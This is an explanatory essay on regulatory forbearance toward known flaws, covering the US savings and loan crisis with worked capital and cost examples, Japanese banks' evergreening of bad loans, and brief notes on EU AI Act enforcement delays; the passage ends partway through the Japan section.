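# Regulatory forbearance toward known flaws: banks, cars, medical devices and lessons for AI

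## What regulatory forbearance is

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's decision, stated or unstated, not to act on a flaw it knows about in something already in use. Most of the writing on the subject concerns banks. When a supervisor finds that losses have worn away a bank's safety margin, it can make the owners put in money, restrict the business, close it, or wait. Regulators of cars and medical devices have the same choice whenever they receive failure reports about a product already in use. Since August 2026, European Union authorities have also had this choice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie chatbots and agents.

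Forbearance has a bad name, mostly because of the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators let hundreds of thrifts (lenders that took deposits and made long-term home loans) stay open although they owed more than they owned. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, thought the blanket condemnation unhelpful. Its *History of the Eighties* (2024), a study from 1997, distinguishes two extremes. The FDIC treats letting one troubled bank run below the safety standard for a limited time while it repairs itself as an ordinary part of supervision. It calls what the thrift regulators did, on a large scale and for years, a high-risk policy. Because the term covers both, calling an act forbearance does not settle whether it was wise.

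### Some vocabulary

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with $100 million of loans and $95 million of deposits has $5 million of capital, or 5 percent of its assets. If borrowers default on $1.5 million, capital falls to $3.5 million and depositors lose nothing. If defaults reach $7 million, the remaining loans are worth $93 million against $95 million of debts, and the bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than its assets are worth. *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson 1993), a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses "insolvent" in this sense and measures assets and debts at market value. An insolvent bank may not look insolvent, because its books may still show the loans at the sums borrowers promised to pay, and its depositors may leave their money where it is.

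They leave it there because deposit insurance, a public guarantee, will repay them up to a limit if the bank fails. The Congressional Research Service (2020), which briefs the US Congress, describes such guarantees as safety nets and capital rules as a way to make their use less likely. Insurance calms panics, but it also gives depositors little reason to make the withdrawals that would otherwise force a failing bank to shut. The decision to shut it therefore falls to the regulator, and the insurer pays if the regulator gets it wrong.

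Product regulators use recalls and incident reports. A recall is the correction or removal of a product already sold, and a software update can count as one. An incident report notifies an authority that a system in use has caused or nearly caused harm. The closest equivalent in banking is the supervisory finding, a written notice in which an examiner tells a firm to correct a specific weakness.

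### The three conditions

A regulator forbears when it has evidence of a flaw and the power to act, but delays acting or relaxes the standard that the flaw breaches. *FDICIA v. Dodd-Frank* (Edwards, 2011), a legal study of US banking reform, defines forbearance more briefly as a regulator choosing not to apply an existing rule to a firm that the rule covers. This definition leaves out what the regulator knew. Read strictly, it also excludes rewriting the rule until the firm passes, although Edwards plainly regards this as forbearance and gives several examples.

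An agency can know about a flaw to different degrees. It may only have evidence in its files, such as a report that nobody has compared with the forty others like it. Its officials may have read the reports and believe that the flaw is real. Or it may have proof that meets the legal standard for compelling a remedy, which for a US car recall means proof of a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Here, a flaw counts as known as soon as the agency has evidence of it in its files. Under a stricter test, an agency could avoid being counted as forbearing by leaving reports unread, or by never starting the investigation that would turn a suspicion into proof.

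Much of what regulators receive is noise, so the low threshold counts some trivial delays as forbearance, such as leaving one stray complaint unanswered for a month. How harshly to judge a delay therefore depends heavily on the grade of knowledge. An unread file suggests poor staffing or sorting, whereas officials who believe the flaw is real and still wait have chosen to delay.

### What falls outside

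An agency that never received evidence of a flaw has failed to detect it, which is different from forbearance. Failed detection may do just as much harm, but the remedy is more inspectors or better reporting, which won't make an agency act on a flaw it already knows about. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart, because a fall in enforcement actions does not by itself prove leniency. Brookings, a US research institute, explains in *Why is bank enforcement declining* that the number of actions depends on how often banks break rules, how often they get caught and how officials choose to respond.

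An agency may also know of a flaw but lack the power to act on it. The chapter on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applied from August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that enforcement started only in August 2026 and that providers of such models could not be fined before then. Officials who learned of a flaw during those twelve months and compelled nothing were not forbearing, because they did not yet have the power to enforce the rules.

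Other claims of powerlessness are less convincing. According to Edwards, US regulators in the 1980s could take over a bank only in narrow circumstances of insolvency, partly because Congress had given them no broader power and partly because they had defined insolvency narrowly. A regulator can change a rule it wrote, so delaying action because of that rule is still forbearance. A lack of money is harder to classify. The fund that insured the thrifts could not have paid for closing all the insolvent ones, and the FDIC concluded that forbearance had become a necessity rather than a choice. This still counts as forbearance because the legal power to act existed, but much of the responsibility shifts to the politicians who would not refill the fund.

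Forbearance is hardest to distinguish from ordinary priority-setting, because no agency can pursue every violation. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners whom Oklahoma and Texas had sentenced to die by lethal injection petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), arguing that the states were using drugs for a purpose the agency had never approved and that untrained staff might cause a painful death. The FDA's commissioner refused to act, replying that the agency's jurisdiction was unclear and that, in any case, it brought enforcement proceedings in such cases only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud, neither of which it saw here.

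The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. An agency has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, and whether its money would do more good elsewhere, and the Court thought agencies were better placed than judges to weigh these questions. It also reasoned that an agency does not coerce anyone by declining to act, and that the decision resembles a prosecutor's choice not to indict. Congress can displace the presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into the statute. The Court gave the example of a labour law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue on finding probable cause of a violation in a union election. It did not decide whether courts could review a general policy of inaction so extreme that the agency abdicates its duties. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but rejected the presumption. He thought courts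 should review refusals to enforce like other agency decisions, and defer when an agency is honestly rationing its resources.

The Court's opinion in *Heckler v. Chaney* settles who may second-guess an agency's inaction, but the commissioner's letter is more useful for judging whether that inaction was forbearance. The FDA declined to act because the complaint fell below its usual threshold, which is priority-setting. Forbearance begins when a flaw meets the agency's usual threshold and the agency still waits, or when the agency moves the threshold to avoid having to act. In practice, officials can nearly always say that other work was more pressing, and American courts seldom test the claim. Velikonja (2025), in *Accountability for Nonenforcement*, notes that agencies can generally defend even large changes in enforcement as reasoned shifts of policy, which *Heckler v. Chaney* then shields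 from review. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA* (2014), discussed in a Harvard Law Review comment, a federal appeals court upheld the FDA's decision not to withdraw approval from potentially dangerous animal drugs.

Lenders also use the word "forbearance" for letting a borrower delay payments. A lender that does this risks its own money, whereas a regulator that forbears risks other people's safety or savings. Both kinds can happen at once. During the pandemic, US banks deferred many borrowers' payments, and Congress temporarily relaxed some of the rules on the banks themselves in four sections of its March 2020 relief act.

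Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a possible cause of forbearance, not a form of it, and in some settings another cause is likelier. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate American utilities. The data fit a model in which well-meaning officials make bad decisions to avoid criticism, and did not fit capture.

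### Four forms

The most open form of forbearance is the waiver, in which the regulator announces that a firm or class of firms may operate below the standard. In the 1980s, US bank regulators granted such waivers to 301 banks that had lent heavily to farmers and energy companies. By the FDIC's count, 236 of these banks survived and 65 failed.

Regulators can forbear by relaxing a rule, which still formally applies to every firm but becomes easier to meet. Thomson records that the thrift regulators cut required capital from about 5 percent of assets to about 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. The bank in the example above, with $3.5 million of capital left after its first losses, would have broken the old rule and met the new one without recovering any of those losses. *The Unholy Trinity*, a study of Indian banking, describes a similar change during the global financial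 crisis. The Reserve Bank of India lowered the amount that banks had to set aside against loans under temporary strain, and troubled banks used this to protect firms whose problems were not temporary.

A regulator can also forbear silently, without announcing it. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, found and repeatedly reported weak lending controls at the Bank of New England while it grew rapidly between 1985 and 1989. The office took no enforcement action until 1989, and the bank failed in January 1991. Congress's auditors concluded that the regulator had relied on management's assurances.

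In the last form of forbearance, a legislature postpones a duty before anyone has to enforce it. In 1987 Congress required regulators to let agricultural banks spread their loan losses over time. According to the FDIC, farm interests had complained that the regulators were applying their own waiver programme too strictly. Under the European Union's original AI Act, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other safety laws already cover. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments. An agency cannot enforce a postponed duty, so the power condition holds only for the state as a whole. A postponement also covers sound and flawed systems alike, so it amounts to forbearance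 only toward systems whose flaws the authorities already knew about.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator facing an uncertain flaw can err by acting against a harmless system or by sparing a harmful one. Needless action is usually easier to see. It has a date and an official's signature, and customers notice that a product they relied on has gone. The manufacturer can put a figure on its loss and has staff to publicise it. People injured by a spared flaw may never learn that it was the cause, or that the government had a report of it. In the model in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk* (Leaver 2002), firms publicise the decisions that go against them, so regulators with reputations to protect decide in the firms' favour more often. Edwards quotes Richard Carnell as saying that "Forbearance is inconspicuous and defers unpleasant consequences."

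Drug approval shares this pattern, though it seems at first to contradict it. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, use the standard labels of Type I error for approving a bad product and Type II error for rejecting a good one. Critics of the FDA have long argued that it fears Type I errors far more. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, one such critique, argues that officials take little blame for withholding useful drugs, except where patients are well organised and vocal, as people with AIDS were. A regulator acts by approving a drug before it is on sale, or by withdrawing a product already in use. In both cases, mistakes made by acting are the conspicuous ones, which favours leaving products in use alone. That advantage can disappear suddenly if a disaster leads investigators back to the file the regulator left unread.

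### Three invented cases

Suppose tests show that a common lift brake can slip. The regulator gives owners until 1 March to replace it and promises not to fine anyone before then. This is forbearance in the form of an open waiver, and it may well be sensible, since the public knows about the risk and when the tolerance ends. If a third of the brakes are still in place on 2 March and the regulator lets the matter drop, it is now tolerating the risk without saying so.

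The EU set such a deadline for marking AI-generated content. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that legislators shortened the grace period, giving certain providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. The grace period mostly gave providers time to meet a new duty. It was forbearance only toward systems whose unmarked output had already led to complaints to the authorities.

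A regulator can forbear even when no one knows how to fix a flaw, because repair is only one remedy. Suppose the software in a hospital monitor misses a rare heart rhythm, and neither the maker nor anyone else knows how to correct it. The regulator can still order a warning, restrict the monitor to patients at low risk of that rhythm, or take it off the market. If it imposes a warning and a restriction that bring the risk within its usual standard, it has not forborne. If it changes nothing because no fix exists, it has forborne, and it needs a better reason, such as evidence that patients would fare worse without the monitor.

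Suppose a carmaker has to replace a steering part in two million cars and its supplier can make 200,000 a month. The regulator orders a recall, has the most dangerous cars repaired first, warns the other owners and publishes a ten-month schedule. This is a slow remedy rather than forbearance, because nobody relaxed a standard and the regulator acted as soon as it could. It would become forbearance if a second supplier offered to double the supply of parts and the regulator did not press the carmaker to accept, or if half a million cars were still unrepaired after ten months and no official asked why.

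## The savings and loan crisis: betting that insolvent lenders would recover

Thrifts took in savings that depositors could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages for up to thirty years. This was profitable as long as thrifts paid savers less interest than they collected from borrowers. Federal policy steered thrifts into this business after the Great Depression, and federal rules barred them from offering adjustable-rate mortgages until 1981, as the banking consultant Bert Ely recounts in an Econlib article. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve set out to end inflation by restricting the money supply. Short-term interest rates rose from about 9 percent in June 1979 to more than 15 percent by March 1980.

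Suppose a thrift has $95 million of deposits and $100 million of new 30-year mortgages at 8 percent, which bring in about $734,000 a month. If the rate on new mortgages then rises to 14 percent, a lender can get the same payments by lending only about $62 million, so nobody will pay more than that for the old loans. If the thrift sold them, it would be $33 million short of what it owes its depositors. Its books still carry the loans at $100 million, so it reports no loss and $5 million of capital.

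The loans are worth $62 million only if every one runs its full term, but in practice people move house and repay early. If the loans had 12 years left, they would be worth about $75 million, and the thrift would still be $20 million short.

Thrifts recorded the loss gradually, as weak income. By Ely's figures, they earned one percentage point less on their mortgages in 1981 than they paid for their funds, and 0.7 of a point less in 1982. On $100 million of loans, a one-point gap costs $1 million a year. With wages and rent added, that would use up $5 million of capital in under five years.

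The thrift industry's tangible capital fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the decade. Tangible capital excludes items such as goodwill that a lender cannot sell separately. By 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets, about one thrift in eight, were insolvent even at book value. The industry's condition looked far worse at market prices. Ely estimates that its liabilities exceeded its assets by about $100 billion in mid-1982, when interest rates were still near their peak.

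The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) guaranteed thrift deposits. It was part of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also chartered and supervised thrifts, so whenever the Bank Board declared a thrift insolvent, its own insurance fund had to pay. A national commission later estimated that closing the 415 insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, while the fund held $6.3 billion. The estimate is rough because the commission assumed that the thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent. Even so, the fund could have covered the bill only if the true cost was about a quarter of the estimate.

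The rest would have had to come from the Treasury, and the Reagan administration firmly opposed spending cash on thrifts. Many officials also thought the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Roger Mehle, a Treasury official, argued that thrifts had no serious problem because borrowers paid them in cash while savers left most of their interest in their accounts. He was right that such a thrift could keep paying its bills for years.

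### Five ways to look solvent

Congress had set the capital minimum at 5 percent by statute. In 1980 it let the Bank Board choose a minimum between 3 and 6 percent, and in the Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 it removed the statutory limits. The Bank Board had cut the minimum to 3 percent by January 1982. The effective minimum was even lower for fast-growing thrifts, because a thrift calculated it on its average deposits over five years. One whose deposits had doubled every year, from $10 million to $160 million, needed 3 percent of the $62 million average, or about 1.2 percent of its current deposits. New thrifts also had twenty years to reach the full minimum. The FDIC calculates that an owner could start with $2 million and have $1.3 billion in assets within a year.

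The Bank Board also wrote looser accounting rules for thrifts than other companies used. From September 1981, a thrift that sold mortgages at a loss because interest rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecorded part as an asset. If the thrift in the example sold its mortgages for $62 million, it would record a loss of $3.8 million in the first year and list the remaining $34.2 million of the loss as an asset. From late 1982, thrifts could also count a rise in the appraised value of their own offices as capital.

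Paper certificates were a third device. FSLIC bought certificates from troubled thrifts, usually with promissory notes instead of cash. The thrift recorded the note as an asset and the certificate as capital. Suppose a thrift had $100 million of assets and $99 million of debts. By swapping $2 million of certificates for $2 million of notes, it could report $102 million of assets and $3 million of capital without receiving any cash. The FDIC ran a similar programme for the savings banks it insured, but restricted their growth and had better results.

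Mergers created the most capital on paper. The FDIC gives the example of a buyer that takes over a thrift with a $100,000 mortgage now worth $80,000 and a $100,000 deposit to repay. The buyer pays nothing, records the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill, and writes it off as an expense over the following years. It also expects the borrower to repay the full $100,000, so it adds the $20,000 discount to its income over about ten years. Before mid-1982, the expense and the income were spread over the same ten years and cancelled out. Then the Bank Board let buyers spread goodwill over forty years. The yearly expense fell to $500 while the yearly income stayed at $2,000, so the buyer could report a profit of $1,500 a year for a decade from taking over an insolvent lender. Goodwill on thrifts' books rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, equal to two-thirds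 of all the capital they reported under the Bank Board's rules.

These rules misled the public and also limited when the regulator could act. The Bank Board based enforcement on its own measure of capital, so it had to wait until a thrift was insolvent by that measure. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts with $360 billion of assets had no tangible capital left, but only 71, with $14.8 billion of assets, were insolvent by the Bank Board's accounting.

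Wider investment powers were the fifth change. They were a form of forbearance as well as deregulation because Congress extended them to hundreds of lenders that the Bank Board already knew were insolvent. In 1980 Congress let federally chartered thrifts finance developers who were buying land and building on it, and it raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 an account. In 1982 it removed the limit on the size of a loan relative to the property's value, so a thrift could lend a developer the whole appraised cost of a project. The Bank Board dropped its rule that shareholder-owned thrifts must have at least 400 shareholders, and developers began buying thrifts. California allowed state-chartered thrifts to invest unlimited sums in property.

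Development loans also made thrifts' accounts look better than they were. The FDIC describes a typical two-year loan of $1 million at 12 percent interest with a 4 percent fee. The thrift added the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee to the loan, making it $1.28 million, and paid itself out of the proceeds. The developer could hardly fall behind during those two years because he had nothing to pay, and the thrift could book the fee as income immediately. Among the fastest-growing thrifts, such fees made up nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984.

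### Gambling for resurrection

Interest rates fell sharply in the second half of 1982, and many thrifts returned to profit the next year. But thrifts without tangible capital still held 35 percent of the industry's assets, and their owners had an incentive to take risks that owners of a sound lender would refuse.

Suppose a thrift has assets worth 95 and owes insured depositors 100. The owners can let the regulator close it, or they can put everything into a property venture that is equally likely to be worth 110 or 70. The venture is a bad investment because it is worth 90 on average, less than the 95 that goes in. Depositors get their 100 back whatever happens, so only the owners and the insurer have anything at stake.

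| | Close now | Venture worth 110 | Venture worth 70 | Average of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 0 | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Insurer | −5 | 0 | −30 | −15 |
| Both together | −5 | +10 | −30 | −10 |

The owners take the bet because their stake is already worthless, so they cannot lose more. The insurer's expected loss rises from 5 to 15. Of the extra 10, 5 goes to the owners as their expected gain, and the bad investment destroys the other 5. If the venture fails and the thrift stays open with assets of 70, its owners need an even riskier bet to recover.

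Owners of a barely solvent thrift are still tempted to gamble. The venture offers an even chance of gaining 15 or losing 25. Owners with 30 of capital would end up with 45 or 5, an average of 25, and would refuse. Owners with 5 of capital would end up with 20 or nothing, an average of 10, and would accept. Owners would stop wanting to take this bet only when their capital reached 15. So when the Bank Board lowered the minimum, it excused weak thrifts and also let others run down the capital that had made their owners careful.

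Insolvent thrifts also needed money to gamble with, and insured savers would send it to whoever paid the best rate. Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million of assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983, mostly on large deposits from savers attracted by high rates, and failed in March 1984. The industry's assets grew by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the rate at banks. Competition for deposits raised costs for healthy lenders too. According to the FDIC, even well-capitalised Texas banks had to offer savers at least half a percentage point more than banks elsewhere.

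Supervision was weakest in these years. The Bank Board usually had five enforcement lawyers, and in 1984 it paid its examiners an average of $24,775, compared with $37,900 at the Federal Reserve. In the district that included Texas, examinations fell by a third after the regional office moved to Dallas in 1983.

It is hard to establish how much of the damage came from deliberate gambling. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, think gambling may well explain most of the growth in losses. Benston and Carhill, two economists who defended forbearance, found that many troubled thrifts had not chosen especially risky strategies. According to the FDIC, a majority were free of serious fraud but had little experience lending to developers, and Ely attributes only about $5 billion of the losses to crime. A naive lender who expects property prices to keep rising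 makes much the same loans as a gambler and costs the insurer just as much.

### Congress and the empty fund

The Bank Board began to tighten supervision in 1984, after Empire failed. It limited the growth of thrifts below the capital minimum and required others to get approval before growing by more than 25 percent a year. The industry's growth fell from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to less than 10 percent in 1985. When the White House budget office refused to fund more examiners, the Bank Board moved its examiners to its regional banks, whose budgets that office did not control. Examination and supervision staff grew from 1,337 in 1984 to 2,986 in 1986.

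Closing insolvent thrifts still required money that only Congress could provide. In July 1985 the Bank Board's own economists estimated that dealing with the thrifts already insolvent would cost more than $15 billion. FSLIC, which insured thrift deposits, had about $5.5 billion. Edwin Gray, the Bank Board's chairman, told a Senate committee that the estimate was an unlikely worst case, but by October he was telling Congress that the fund needed about $15 billion. Romer and Weingast argue that Congress was the main source of forbearance from then until 1987, and they support this by tracing two years of delay.

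In 1986 both banking committees drafted bills to refill the fund. Jim Wright of Texas, the House majority leader, took the House bill off the calendar after Texas bankers and developers complained to him about strict regulators. He put it back only after Gray assured him the regulators would cooperate with struggling Texas thrifts. The House then voted for up to $15 billion. The Senate version offered $3 billion, and neither chamber would accept the unrelated banking and housing clauses the other wanted. Both bills died at the end of the session.

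The thrifts' trade association lobbied in 1987 for a fund of only $5 billion. Its weak members wanted more time, and its healthy members knew the industry would have to repay whatever FSLIC borrowed. Taxpayers had the most to lose, but few were paying attention. In May the House voted 258 to 153 against an amendment by Fernand St Germain, the chairman of its banking committee, to raise the sum to $15 billion.

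Romer and Weingast analysed that vote statistically and estimate that a typical Democrat outside the banking committee had a 41 percent chance of supporting the larger sum in a state with one healthy thrift per district, and a 19 percent chance in a state with ten. Campaign money from the industry's two largest political committees made no clear difference. The result shows who opposed paying more, but it is weak evidence of who wanted leniency, because both versions of the bill required regulators to go easy on weak thrifts.

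The law that passed in August 1987 gave FSLIC $10.8 billion, capped at $3.75 billion a year. It also allowed thrifts in depressed farming and oil regions to stay open with capital of 0.5 percent of assets. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had just reported that the fund was $6 billion in the red and could face claims of up to $50 billion.

The administration shares the blame. The FDIC stresses that the administration opposed cash spending from the start and resisted the 1984 crackdown. Romer and Weingast accept that the president could have opposed Congress but did not, and that the Bank Board had favoured leniency until 1985. Members of Congress also had some excuse for doubting Gray, since agencies often predict disaster when they ask for money, and the Bank Board's own accounting made the industry look sound.

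During 1988 the Bank Board disposed of 222 thrifts with $116 billion of assets, paying largely with notes, guarantees and tax breaks, which ultimately cost more than cash would have. By the end of that year FSLIC had a deficit of $75 billion. The crisis hardly came up in the presidential election. In February 1989, shortly after taking office, President Bush proposed a rescue, and in August Congress abolished both the Bank Board and FSLIC. It created the Resolution Trust Corporation to close the insolvent thrifts and gave it about $50 billion, less than half of what Congress eventually authorised. The corporation had dealt with 747 thrifts by mid-1995.

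### The final bill

*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by the FDIC economists Curry and Shibut, gives the fullest account and puts the total for 1986 to 1995 at $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of this and the thrift industry $29.1 billion. About $7 billion of the taxpayers' share was indirect, mostly tax revenue that the Treasury gave up when buyers of failed thrifts claimed special benefits. The FDIC's earlier history gave a slightly higher total of just over $160 billion, including $132 billion from taxpayers, based on a 1996 GAO estimate.

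Other published figures run from under $100 billion to $500 billion, mostly because they count different things. Some leave out either the FSLIC years or the industry's share. The largest include thirty or forty years of interest on the money the government borrowed for the cleanup. Curry and Shibut exclude this interest and compare it to the interest on a mortgage. Someone who buys a $100,000 house with a 30-year loan at 10 percent pays more than $300,000 in total, but the house still costs $100,000.

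Their count begins in 1986, the year FSLIC became insolvent, so it omits about $12 billion that the FDIC's tables show for thrifts that failed between 1980 and 1985. It also omits damage to the wider economy, such as money spent on unneeded office buildings. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1992 that the crisis had cost $200 billion in lost output by 1990, but this estimate depends heavily on guesses about what people would otherwise have built.

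Withdrawing the leniency also exposed the government to large legal claims. The 1989 law phased out goodwill as capital, leaving many thrifts that had taken over insolvent rivals on the Bank Board's promise that goodwill would count without enough capital. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had broken its contracts with them. By July 2000, 141 buyers had sued, and a court had awarded one California bank $909 million.

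### What delay added

These totals include losses that forbearance did not cause. Thrifts had already lost a great deal by 1980, and somebody would have had to repay their depositors whatever the regulators did. The cost of delay is the total minus what prompt closure would have cost, which economists can only estimate because the government never took that course.

DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, started with the 996 thrifts, almost a quarter of those insured, that failed the Bank Board's capital test at the end of 1979. Their sample therefore included thrifts that later recovered as well as those that later failed. They dropped the 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and traced the other 952 until July 1992. By then 186 were still independent, and 532 had either failed or merged into a thrift that later failed. Most of the rest had become part of thrifts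 or banks that survived.

DeGennaro and Thomson estimated what each thrift's assets and debts were worth at the market interest rates of late 1979, as in the mortgage example above. They treated any shortfall, plus the expense of closing, as the cost of acting in 1980. This came to $8.36 billion, or $14.71 billion on their most pessimistic assumptions. They compared this with the cost of the 361 thrifts that regulators had closed directly, which was $49.7 billion at the time of closure. To make the figures comparable, they discounted the later cost to 1980 at the interest rate on government bonds, which reduced it to $20.34 billion. By their central estimate, waiting more than doubled the cost, and even on their most pessimistic assumptions it added about $5.6 billion.

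Some of the study's methods make forbearance look cheaper than it was. It assigned no cost to the 103 thrifts that merged into lenders outside the group studied, although those lenders later failed at a cost of $12 billion in 1980 dollars. It also used the government's cost estimates from the time of closure, which usually turned out too low.

The assumption that helps their case most is that closing expenses would have been 0.5 percent of assets. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, think that is too low. They cite a study of bank failures in the 1980s in which legal and administrative expenses averaged 10 percent of assets, although Thomson replied that the true figure was about 3.5 percent. The 952 thrifts had about $140 billion of assets. At 3.5 percent, prompt closure would have cost around $12.5 billion, still much less than forbearance.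 At about 9 percent the advantage disappears, unless some of the merged thrifts are also counted. Selling off almost a quarter of the industry in a single year might well have pushed expenses up. FSLIC had only $6.5 billion at the end of 1980, so it could not have paid for prompt closure even at the lowest of these expense rates.

Later estimates of the cost of delay are larger, partly because they cover more thrifts. American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says* reported on a 1991 Congressional Budget Office study of 1,130 thrifts that had failed or soon would. The study found that closing them as soon as they became insolvent would have saved $66 billion of the $127 billion they cost. DeGennaro and Thomson point out that this estimate leaves out every thrift that recovered, so it counts only the cases where waiting failed. It also did not fully adjust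 for inflation or for the advantage of paying later.

Ely attributes more than half of the final losses to compound interest on losses the thrifts had already made, and says mid-1983 was the best time to close them. But the government would also have paid interest if it had borrowed to close them in 1983. A rough check still supports his date. If the $25 billion cost of closure in early 1983 had grown at 9 percent a year, it would have reached about $46 billion by 1990, less than a third of the final bill. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the cost of delay, because nearly 500 new thrifts opened between 1980 and 1986, and some thrifts that failed later had been solvent in 1983.

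Defenders of forbearance are right that interest rates fell, as regulators had bet they would, and that the old mortgages regained much of their value. But thrifts gained less from a fall in rates than they had lost from a rise of the same size, because borrowers refinance when rates fall. GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987) counted 445 thrifts that had received forbearance since December 1982 because their capital was below 3 percent. DeGennaro and Thomson report that the GAO followed 222 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules in December 1982. By September 1986, 77 had closed, merged or needed help, 80 were still insolvent and 65 were solvent again, only 25 of them with capital above 3 percent. Waiting was closer to an even bet for 916 thrifts that had started out barely solvent, of which about 280 had climbed above 3 percent and 186 had become insolvent.

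If a lender recovered, the insurer escaped a loss, but the owners kept any profit beyond that. Kane and Yu argue that an insurer bearing most of the risk should have taken shares in return, as a private insurer would. They add a 20 percent annual return on the shares it never received to the cost of forbearance. This steep charge makes waiting look worse than a comparison of the government's actual bills would.

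The economist Lawrence White argued in 1991 that by 1986 it was too late for FSLIC to save much. The FDIC's account partly supports this, since growth had slowed by then and the worst development loans were already on the books. Kane and Yu tested the claim by estimating the market value of every insured thrift at the end of each year from 1985 to 1989. The insolvent thrifts' combined shortfall rose from $31.8 billion in 1985 to $50.7 billion in 1988, even though closures during 1988 had removed thrifts with another $27.5 billion of shortfall. By their figures, keeping the insolvent thrifts open from 1986 into 1987 may have paid off under some assumptions, because 367 of the 1,194 became solvent again that year. Keeping the rest open into 1988 lost money under every constant rate of disposal costs they tried.

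Their test may be somewhat unfair to White. They valued property with a price index that they acknowledge understated how far prices had fallen. Some of the losses that appeared in 1987 and 1988 may therefore have already existed in 1985, and closing the thrifts then would only have revealed them sooner. The case for closing insolvent thrifts in 1983 does not depend on that index, because most of the bad development loans had not yet been made.

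## Japan's banks: hiding bad loans behind new ones

American regulators made insolvent thrifts look solvent by rewriting the accounting rules. Japanese banks got much the same result in the 1990s by lending insolvent companies enough money to keep paying interest, so the old loans never had to appear as bad. Economists call this evergreening. The Ministry of Finance, which supervised the banks until 1998, accepted the resulting capital figures. A bank could keep a failing borrower going only while the ministry let it count the loan at full value, and the ministry could call the bank sound only if such borrowers survived.

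Japan's banks had lent heavily against land, and the trouble began when share and land prices collapsed. Shares lost about 60 percent of their value within three years of their 1989 peak. In April 1992 the ministry announced that the 21 major banks had 7 to 8 trillion yen of loans in arrears, of which collateral and guarantees covered all but 2 to 3 trillion. The same banks had 17 trillion yen of unrealised gains on their securities, which made the uncovered loans look manageable. But *The Japanese Banking Crisis* (Himino, 2021) reports that the ministry and the central bank, the Bank of Japan, both privately put the banking system's bad loans at 30 to 50 trillion yen that year, or 6 to 10 percent of national output. The system had only about 30 trillion yen of capital. The published figure left out loans made by the banks' affiliated lenders, as well as doubtful loans on which borrowers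 were still paying interest, even if the bank had lent them the money to pay it.

### How a new loan hides an old one

Under the international rule that applied fully in Japan from 1993, a bank with foreign operations needed capital of at least 8 percent of its assets, weighted by risk. Purely domestic banks needed 4 percent. Ordinary company loans carried full weight, so a bank with foreign operations that held only such loans needed capital of at least 8 percent of their value.

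Suppose such a bank has 1,000 billion yen of loans and 910 billion of deposits, so its capital is 90 billion, or 9 percent of loans. One borrower, a property developer, owes 40 billion at 2.5 percent interest, has no collateral left and cannot pay the 1 billion of interest due this year. If the bank admits that the developer is in danger of bankruptcy, it has to set aside about 70 percent of the loan, the share that regulators expected from 1999. This 28 billion yen provision reduces capital to 6.4 percent of loans. To return to 8 percent, the bank would have to raise about 16 billion of new capital or cut its lending by a fifth.

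Instead, the bank can lend the developer another 1 billion, which the developer hands straight back as interest. The developer now owes 41 billion. The bank records 1 billion of income, and its capital ratio rises slightly. The bank can repeat this every year, and low interest rates made it cheap to do so.

The bank could also formally ease the loan's terms, for instance by cutting the interest rate, and then place the loan in a milder category that required reserves of at most 15 percent. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap think this helps explain why so many rescues took the form of eased terms (*Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, 2008). The table ignores the bank's other income and costs.

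| What the bank does | Loans after reserves (billion yen) | Reported capital (billion yen) | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the loan is bad | 972 | 62 | 6.4% |
| Eases the terms | 994 | 84 | 8.5% |
| Lends the interest | 1,001 | 91 | 9.1% |

If the developer can really repay only 12 billion, the bank's true capital is 62 billion in every row.

### Why the ministry went along

The ministry helped shape these figures. Every spring, bankers came to its offices one by one, and according to a 1992 newspaper editorial that Himino quotes, these meetings in effect settled what profits each bank would report. Until 1998, banks also needed official approval to set money aside against bad loans.

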